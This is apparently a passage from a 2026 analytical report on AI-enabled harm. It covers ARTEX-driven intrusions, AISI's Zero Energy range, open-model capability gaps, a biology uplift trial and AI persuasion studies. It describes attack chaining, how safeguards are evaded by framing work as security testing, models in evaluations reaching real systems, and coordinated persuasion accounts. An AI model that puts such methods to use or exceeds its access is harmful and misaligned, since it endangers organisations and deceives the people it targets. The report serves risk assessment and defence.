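A year after GTG-1002, criminals no longer had to build such a framework themselves. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Chismon et al., 2026) warns about "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Their makers generally designed them for authorised security tests. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

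The best-known of these packages is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer released in July 2026. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX has several AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out. It contains no model of its own, so the user connects one from another company. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting a system to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

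#### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX works with leading American models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese ones. The most common was from DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family. The FBI attributes its popularity to its balance of ability and price and its lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing. The NCSC also pointed to cheap open models, and to resellers who illegally sell access to other models.

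Attackers could even use the AI services an operation breaks into to supply its computing. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services and then using the stolen access to hunt for more.

The evidence about models is biased toward less careful attackers. The FBI's finding comes from attackers' ARTEX installations that researchers were able to examine. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that ARTEX originally left its control panel open to the internet, often with the default password, and that many users never secured it. More careful attackers might use stronger models and reveal much less about them.

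#### What the attacks looked like

McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, describe one campaign against more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator's agents tried stolen passwords, public sign-up pages, unprotected storage and weaknesses in login services, often at the same time. They sent almost every request from a different internet address, using more than 220 against a single target, so blocking individual addresses did little to stop them.

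Most of the attempts failed. In one that succeeded, the agents began with a stolen login to a company's code storage, which they used to reach its cloud systems and copy more secrets. At the same time, they moved from one stolen account to another until they had administrator control over a group of servers. They relied mostly on stolen credentials and overly generous permissions, so the damage depended on combining individually minor openings.

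The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice from 5 December, describes the same pattern more generally. The attacks rapidly chain several low-level configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. The notice is the most direct official support for the premise about chaining.

The attack on the European Commission is the most prominent case, though outsiders know little about how it worked. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it four days later (Xinhua, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*, 2026). Staff took several applications offline. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and other personnel services for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026).

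A Commission spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but declined to name the tool. The news outlet Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff data as a whole, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand. At least part of the disruption came from the Commission's own decision to shut systems down, but that disruption still counts as harm from the attack.

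#### Whether familiar weaknesses mean that little skill was involved

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. CISA likewise concluded in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these frameworks don't change the techniques or the vulnerabilities, but increase the speed of attacks, the number of targets and the variety of routes that attackers try.

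Advanced models behaved similarly in security evaluations that went wrong over the summer. Martin reported in September that models from four leading companies had reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

But a familiar kind of weakness can still take skill to find. Many of the attacks in the FBI's alert began with neglected systems such as supplier portals and staff applications, which companies often build for themselves. An attacker can't look up the flaws in a program that only one company uses, so an agent has to discover them, even if they belong to a type that has been in textbooks for twenty years. Capture-the-flag tasks test this sort of ability, so skill tests are still relevant, but the autumn attacks suggest that the useful level of skill is well below the top of the scale.

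The NCSC sees no capability in the tools beyond what a typical attacker already had, while the FBI warns that people with very little expertise can now run complex operations. Both can be right, because the tools may save professionals time and give beginners knowledge they lack. Giving beginners knowledge is a form of skill uplift. It comes from the model's general competence, which a test of the hardest task a model can solve measures only indirectly.

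#### Noise and speed

The attacks were easy to notice. ARTEX agents often put words like "pentest" in the names of accounts and files they created, and they made many failed requests. The NCSC considers the frameworks easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be harder to detect. According to the FBI, these signs often don't protect the victim because the attack can finish before defenders have coordinated a response. In its December notice, the FBI therefore recommends letting software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with people reviewing the decision afterwards.

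Short bursts could overstate an attack's overall speed, as in the PaperCut campaign. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion that used a different framework and sent 56 requests to Amazon's cloud service in 141 milliseconds, or almost 400 a second. The whole intrusion lasted 16 days, so a defender who missed the burst would still have had more than two weeks to find the intruder.

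Noisy attacks are also the easiest to attribute to AI. A state-backed group that used a strong model to find one zero-day and then moved slowly through a network might leave no sign of AI. The conclusion that attackers used familiar methods therefore applies only to the attacks investigators recognised as using AI, which probably underrepresent the most skilled attacks.

#### How large the rise was

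No agency has published a count. CISA reported "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). McCarthy and Ramati come closest to giving counts over time. Wiz had linked nine publicly disclosed incidents by the end of October, and companies disclosed twenty more in the next three weeks. Requests for Wiz's help with incidents tripled.

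These figures probably reflect a real increase, but they also depend on how well investigators recognise ARTEX. Once they know what its traces look like, they can identify attacks they would earlier have attributed to a person or an ordinary script. Wiz also sells protection against such attacks. A third count, from an internet survey, found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that about 90% of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the software on 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count is better evidence that the withdrawal failed to stop the spread than of how many people used ARTEX for crime.

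Public alarm can also exceed what the evidence supports. In mid-November, outages affected Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several large banks just as the FBI issued its warning. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of them.

The harm that investigators have confirmed is serious for the victims but far below AI companies' thresholds for catastrophe. Attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case, they compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. The FBI's alert says this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems, while the version reprinted as Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. The difference matters because thousands of attempts may have produced few break-ins.

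### What the order of events in 2026 can show

The timing of these attacks also helps compare the importance of peak skill and orchestration. The best models became much more capable in the spring, but the largest visible rise in attacks came months later, along with packaged tools and cheaper models.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to finish The Last Ones |
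| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI could transform cyber operations within months |
| July | ARTEX appears |
| August | The FBI's earliest date for criminal use of ARTEX; the PaperCut campaign begins |
| September | Software makers have issued record numbers of fixes, with no comparable rise in attacks |
| October | The ARTEX developer withdraws it; the European Commission detects an attack |
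| November | The FBI and the NCSC warn of widespread attacks with packaged tools |

A supporter of the argument can read this as a natural experiment. Attacks rose when anyone could download orchestration software. If peak skill were the main cause of harm, they should have risen soon after April instead.

This reading depends on a quiet summer, but the evidence for one is limited. The September observation comes from a sentence in a news article, not from attack statistics. That sentence compares attacks with an exceptional increase in software fixes, so a smaller rise in attacks could have gone unmentioned. On 9 September, Google was already reporting that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly used AI to automate and scale their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). The NCSC later dated the start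 of the rise to September. The increase may have begun gradually in late summer and become obvious only in October.

#### Restricted access to the strongest models

Attackers may have been unable to use Mythos Preview's new skills in April because they lacked access to the model. Anthropic did not release it to the general public, and wanted to study its offensive abilities before widening access. If few criminals could use the model, the lack of an immediate rise in attacks is almost no evidence of what they would have done with it. Someone who believes that peak skill is extremely dangerous would also have predicted no immediate rise, because of the restrictions.

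Under this explanation, the April-to-September gap is not evidence that peak skill is harmless. The explanation doesn't account for the attacks that followed, which mostly used models far cheaper than Mythos Preview. Those attacks are still evidence that criminals can do considerable damage without the strongest systems. Nobody knows yet what criminals would do with the strongest systems, and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats progress in frontier models as a new risk for every organisation.

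#### Delay

New technology usually takes time to reach criminals, who have to hear about it, build and test tools, and find customers for what they steal. On this view, the autumn attacks were a delayed effect of improvements in AI skill, and nothing special happened when ARTEX appeared.

A delay of several months is plausible, but if attackers were catching up with the spring's most capable models, investigators should increasingly have found those models, or others equally strong, behind the attacks. The FBI instead found mostly DeepSeek's cheap family. The delay also seems to depend on whether a convenient tool is available. GTG-1002 had to write its own framework, whereas criminals were misusing ARTEX about a month after its release. Part of the delay may therefore have been the wait for someone to publish such a tool, which is close to the claim about orchestration.

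#### Open models that had become good enough

The most serious rival explanation is that the open models themselves crossed a threshold of skill. This may have been a lower threshold than finding zero-days in a hardened browser, such as the ability to find common flaws and recover from routine errors without help. ARTEX would have been useless with a model that failed at every second step. If this explanation is right, a test of skill could have predicted the rise, as long as evaluators ran it on cheap open models at the right level of difficulty.

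AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 give this explanation some support. By July, one of these open models could match a leading closed model from February on narrow tasks, and the other could occasionally finish The Last Ones.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, however. GTG-1002 was already running most of its operations with a Claude model in September 2025. If open models then lagged by the four to seven months that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, equally capable ones would have appeared between January and April 2026, several months before ARTEX and the autumn attacks. This estimate is rough because it applies one model's gap to others, and the gap may once have been larger. Still, it suggests that the necessary skill was available for a while before attackers widely used it.

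When attackers moved to open models, they also no longer had to deceive a model trained to refuse, and no company could watch their activity and ban them, as Anthropic had banned GTG-1002. Prices fell too, so they could afford to keep trying when most attempts failed. Any of these changes could have contributed to the rise, even if neither skill nor orchestration had improved.

The sequence therefore doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The attacks probably needed a model with enough general competence, a scaffold that made it easy to direct, and cheap, unsupervised access. Researchers could test the relative importance of the first two by running open models from 2025 and mid-2026 on the same practice network, first with ARTEX and then with a much simpler scaffold. If the older models did nearly as well as the newer ones with ARTEX, the scaffold was the main change. If the older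 models failed with both scaffolds, the open models' gain in skill made the autumn attacks possible.

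## The case that rare skills still drive the worst harm

The autumn 2026 attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, so they are poor evidence about targets with few such weaknesses. If the best-defended organisations also control the systems whose failure would do the most damage, the worst harm may still depend on skills that few attackers have.

### Hardened targets

The expected harm from a kind of attack is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the average loss per success. Suppose criminals break into 20,000 small firms in a year and cost each one £50,000, or £1 billion in total. An attack that stopped a country's payment system for a week might cost £20 billion. A 5% chance of one such attack each year would carry the same expected harm as all 20,000 break-ins. If attackers can't get into the payment system with ordinary techniques, they gain nothing by trying those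 techniques more often, but a rise in peak skill could raise that 5% a great deal.

An attacker may also need the rare skill only once. After an expert has written an exploit, people who could never have written it can copy it. WannaCry did its damage with a leaked exploit, so an expert's work can lead to mass harm even when the people who use it have little expertise.

In April 2026, just after Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" that the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported the first results on 1 December 2026.

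#### How AISI hardened the network

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. The network has three separate domains, for corporate systems, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder to read or alter. They also run software that looks for malicious activity.

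Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted weaknesses, so the models had to find their own way in.

Each model started with a machine that could reach the network but without login credentials for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain, which it had to prove by recovering a protected form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

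#### What the three models achieved

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). With so few runs, even a perfect record leaves some doubt about reliability. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is 74%.

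Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its ranges.

This is good evidence that rare skills matter against hardened targets. Sol had scored only six points below GPT-6 Astra on the flaw-finding test SEC-Bench Pro, but it never got through Zero Energy. The models that could work out new techniques got through every time.

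The comparison doesn't establish that inventing techniques made the difference. The Astra models also had to keep a long operation going, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI could distinguish between these explanations by giving Sol the techniques the Astra models worked out. If Sol then finished the range, invention was the bottleneck. If it still failed, it probably lacked the ability to carry out a long attack.

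The result also fills a gap in the evidence for the Critical rating, which OpenAI had supported with tests of zero-day exploits. AISI believes both Astra models have also met the definition's other clause, which covers novel attacks from start to finish.

#### What could have made the range easier

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it used a pre-release version. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then released the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want wider access.

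AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into one of the company's outward-facing machines. In effect, they started with a foothold already in place. Real attackers often get one with a stolen password or a deceptive email, so the result is still relevant, but it is weak evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

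AISI turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked any fixes issued since the start of September. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

The most important omission was probably a security team. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alarms. In the race model, a team that stops intruders after an average of one hour would beat an attack that averages 15.4 hours about 94% of the time. Against such a team, the AI models might have attacked more quietly, or they might have failed. AISI drew no conclusion about whether the AI models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network.

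Other omissions, however, may have lowered the results. Zorz reports that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

#### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. It was most concerned about networks that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

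The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It advised them to take systems off the internet if those systems don't need to be there, and to install fixes on the rest within hours instead of days. An organisation that can't scan, update or monitor an old internet-facing system should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that an attacker may already be inside.

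This response also answers the argument about hardened targets. The models showed a rare skill against a strong network, while the NCSC worried most about weak networks. A more skilled attacker can break into those too, usually with less effort. The result shows that good defences no longer guarantee safety from AI models, but not that most of the extra harm will fall on well-defended organisations.

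### Whether one general ability lies behind every score

A more capable model may reason better, notice its mistakes sooner and need fewer attempts. These improvements would help it solve harder puzzles, finish more long operations and work faster. If general ability affects all of these so strongly, evaluators can use a test of peak skill to predict chaining, autonomy and speed, because these properties, though distinct, would usually improve together.

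Published scores are compatible with this view. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the leading American models rank in the same order on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and the correlation across the three pairs of results is 0.98. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score.

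But a correlation based on three points means little. If the two measures were unrelated, three points would still produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight. Also, one of the points is an average of several models, which hides any differences among them.

Even a high correlation in a much larger sample could mislead, because models have improved at almost everything over time. Suppose each of two test scores is the sum of a shared general ability and a separate ability that only that test measures. If each separate ability has a variance of 1, and the general ability has a variance of V among the models in the sample, then:

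correlation = V / (V + 1)

Models released over two years differ greatly in general ability. If V is 9, the correlation is 0.90. Models released within a few months of one another are more alike, and if V falls to 1, the correlation is only 0.50 with the same tests. Evaluators usually want to compare a new model with its closest rivals, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Much can remain unexplained. For example, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but not on the range.

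Two abilities can also improve at different times even if they have a common cause. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models' average success rate on its hard self-contained tasks stayed near zero until the middle of 2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. But the models still depended on people to set goals, direct the operation and correct errors.

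The first model to complete The Last Ones arrived the following April. An evaluator who relied on the 2025 puzzle scores would have overestimated what models could already do in a whole attack, but would have had several months' warning of what was coming. However, Irregular attributes the rise in scores partly to better scaffolds and tools, so even the puzzle scores didn't measure the models' skill alone.

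Speed is harder to infer from a score. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median time was 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's. If a defender responds after 24 hours on average, and the medians are used as average attack times, the race model gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 61% chance of finishing before the defender responds and GPT-6 Astra a 36% chance. The newer model was faster, as the common-cause argument predicts, but an evaluator who recorded only whether each model succeeded would have missed a difference that could decide many attacks.

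### How soon open models catch up

Skills that only the best models have today may be widely available within months. Defenders could therefore use peak-skill tests on those models to anticipate future attacks, even if current attackers use much weaker models.

The warning matters most when the skill reaches open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor or withdraw. Through most of 2025, open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests. In July 2026, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months.

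The newest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. It compares Moonshot AI's latest open model with a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after the closed model, and made its weights available to download in November, five months after. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

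AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of the ranges and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is much too small to rank them. Neither model finished Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so if open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one would match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

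Developers can try to lengthen the delay. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). But the model still matched Mythos 5, and it did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. The model may have been more dangerous before the reduction. If so, the delay partly reflects Moonshot's choice and could shrink if another developer chose differently.

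By the time an open model acquires a skill, using that skill may also cost much less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for 800 of these tasks with Claude and more than 35,000 with DeepSeek. Evaluators who tested the closed model would have learned of the skill early, but if they had relied on its price, they would have greatly underestimated how often attackers could afford to use that skill.

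This argument is a good reason to test the best models, but a weaker reason to test them with puzzles. An evaluator could get equally early and more specific warning by running those models on whole operations. For example, a forecast based only on browser exploits would not have predicted Kimi K3's success on The Last Ones.

The delay also predicts when attackers could have a skill, but they may not use it until much later. Defenders therefore need to know how scaffolds and access are spreading, as well as what skills next year's open models will have.

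### The AISLE dispute

The security firm AISLE responded to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview with *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which argues that the advantage lies in the system around the model and that finding serious flaws doesn't depend on having one of the best models. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter that largely agrees with AISLE, describes the evidence.

Anthropic had highlighted a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, an operating system. AISLE tested eight models on the same flaw, and all eight detected it. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. It also correctly judged the flaw to be critical. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. The models' rankings changed completely from one security task to another,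 which AISLE calls a "jagged frontier".

If AISLE is right, all three arguments above are weaker, because finding these flaws is no longer a rare skill, no single score can represent every ability, and attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up.

However, AISLE knew which flaw to test because Anthropic had already announced it, an advantage that Mythos Preview lacked. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code is much easier than finding that piece in a large program.

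Testing a model on a flawed function alone doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise across a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of the sound functions would get a perfect score on that test, yet it would raise about 501 alarms across the program, only one of them real. Even after the flaw is found, someone still has to write a working exploit.

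AISLE has a reasonable answer, because a good system can deal with false alarms. If checking each function took 20,000 tokens, the smallest model could check the whole program for $22. The system could then send the 501 alarms to a stronger model or test them automatically. On this account, a cheap, unreliable model is useful if something else filters its output, much as retries can make up for an unreliable step in an attack. How well this works depends on the false-alarm rate and how easily the system can check an alarm.

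AISLE's record is impressive evidence that its system can find real flaws. Resilient Cyber credits the system with finding more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed, including all 12 that the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed in their January 2026 release. This record supports the claim about small models only if small models did the difficult part of the work.

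Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. AISLE's business depends on its system, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Anthropic sells access to models, so it benefits if customers believe the model matters more.

An independent project called MOAK partly supports AISLE's position. Niv Hoffman and Yair Saban built a system of five AI agents that collect information about a known flaw, write an exploit and check whether it works. It exploited 174 of 178 flaws that real attackers had already used, all of them published after the models' training data ended. The system used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, neither of which finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests. Resilient Cyber also gives a lower success rate for these models, about 80%, but even that would be enough for a great deal of crime.

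MOAK's models were still among the best of their time, and the flaws were already public. The project therefore shows that a good system can do a lot without the very best model, which is a weaker claim than AISLE's. On Zero Energy, where the models had to find a route themselves, changing the model changed the result from failure in every attempt to success in every completed run.

### What tests of full autonomy can hide

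Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that early evaluation frameworks mainly tested whether a model could complete an entire intrusion without human help. Such tests have an "autonomy-first bias". They record whether the whole attack succeeded, which can hide progress on the steps where expertise is scarce. A model can make attacks much cheaper while a person still directs them.

Suppose a team needs 100 hours of expert work for each attack, 80 to develop an exploit and 20 for everything else. A model that cuts the 80 hours to 8 reduces the total to 28, so the same team can carry out about 3.6 times as many attacks. If the model can't do the other work, it will still score zero on a test of full autonomy.

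The 2025 results fit this criticism. A full-autonomy test alone would have shown little change that year, but a skilled criminal might have noticed a large one, because Irregular's hard tasks involved the kind of expert work that had previously limited attacks.

The example also shows why progress on the bottleneck step eventually stops being enough. Even if the model did all the exploit work instantly, the team would still need 20 hours per attack, so it could carry out at most five times as many attacks as before. Further growth would have to come from automating those 20 hours of work. Autonomy and orchestration would then be the bottleneck, and a peak-skill test would miss the most important improvements.

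Irregular's own analysis from late 2025 similarly found that constraints on attacks were moving toward "system design, integration, and deployment choices rather than raw model capability". Irregular wants evaluators to test whether a model measurably speeds up the steps of a real attack, not just whether it can write exploit code in isolation, so its criticism is not a defence of relying on puzzles. Irregular sells such evaluations, so it benefits if developers find their current tests too narrow.

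The criticism applies less to OpenAI's current rules, under which a model can reach either threshold just by being able to find and exploit flaws.

### Which harms each side explains better

Rare skills better explain the worst harm when defenders have closed the easy routes. A spy who wants the research of one carefully protected company can't choose an easier victim. If the chance of getting in with ordinary methods is close to zero, thousands of fast attempts will mostly set off alarms. Rare skills also matter for zero-days in software that millions of organisations use, because even well-run organisations have no fix to install.

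Integration, speed and low cost explain the harm that investigators have so far connected to AI better than rare skills do. Attackers reached most of the victims through familiar weaknesses, using models well below the best available. Better scores on the hardest exploit tasks would not have predicted which organisations suffered or when the attacks would spread.

No recorded AI attack has come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the argument that rare skills drive the worst harm depends on test ranges and on reasoning about what skilled attackers could do. The lack of such an attack is only mildly reassuring, because developers have restricted access to the most skilled models.

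The two explanations may also become harder to separate, because an attacker with an unrestricted model like GPT-6.2 Astra would have both rare skill and high throughput. At Astra's median cost, a thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. If open models reach Astra's level in 2027, break-ins at organisations that had installed every fix and protected their passwords would be strong evidence that skill had been holding attackers back. If the victims were still mostly organisations with old, neglected systems, cheap and well-organised attacks would remain the better explanation.

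## Biology, persuasion and military targeting

A cyberattack happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI agent with the right access can carry out every stage. Other kinds of harm involve steps that software can't take by itself, such as handling materials in a laboratory or getting a stranger to listen. Outside cybersecurity, tests of peak skill may therefore overstate a danger as well as miss one.

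### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether access to such models helped beginners do real laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

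For eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They had no written instructions or human help. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and proven forecasters to predict the results of a study of wet lab skill uplift before they were released.

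| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast completion of the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Actual completion | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25-fold improvement the forecasters expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, the trial would have had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference. The trial does show that the forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI.

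Other results suggest that the models gave modest help. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a group that leads at an early stage tends to lead at later ones too. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

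#### Why the written scores did not carry over

Much laboratory skill is physical, and people learn it by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A written test can check whether a model knows what a healthy sample looks like, but not whether a beginner following its advice can keep a sample healthy.

Beginners may also have been poor at getting good answers from the models, for instance because they didn't know what to ask. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But in a computer-only study by Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, non-experts with AI beat an internet-only group on nearly all tasks and beat experts on several. Beginners can evidently get expert-level answers when someone gives them a well-defined question, but in the laboratory they had to work out the question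 themselves.

In a task that required participants to choose the correct materials, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI made their first requests sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

High scores on written biology tests overstated what beginners could do, unlike Kimi K3's weak results on exploit tests, which gave little sign that it could take over a simulated company network. The trial was also easier than a real project, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require people to combine the tasks into one process.

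The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for newer ones. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the physical skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test far more designs than before, and that automated laboratories may eventually do the physical work. Connecting a model to such a laboratory would remove the main obstacle these beginners faced, even if the model's scores on written tests stayed the same.

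### Persuasion in one conversation and through many accounts

Researchers can measure persuasion more easily than laboratory skill, because a conversation takes only minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

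AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, though the debaters included four world champions and could win cash prizes. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

#### The effect of writing more

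The researchers then made the AI write messages about as long as a debater's and send them about as slowly. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

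The amount of information seems to explain most of the AI's lead over the best humans. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg and published in *Science*, had also linked persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims. In the newer experiments, the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of true ones, and people were barely more likely to feel deceived by a persuader who made more false claims.

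The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Even with both limits, the AI did as well as coached champions, which takes considerable skill. But an evaluator who tested only short messages would have concluded that AI was no more persuasive than the best humans.

#### Reach and persistence

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Any effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

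A single conversation might then seem fairly harmless. The argument about coordinated accounts is that one operator could run thousands of automated accounts that pose as unrelated people, repeatedly approach the same person, and appear to agree with one another. The danger would come from this coordination, even if each message were quite ordinary.

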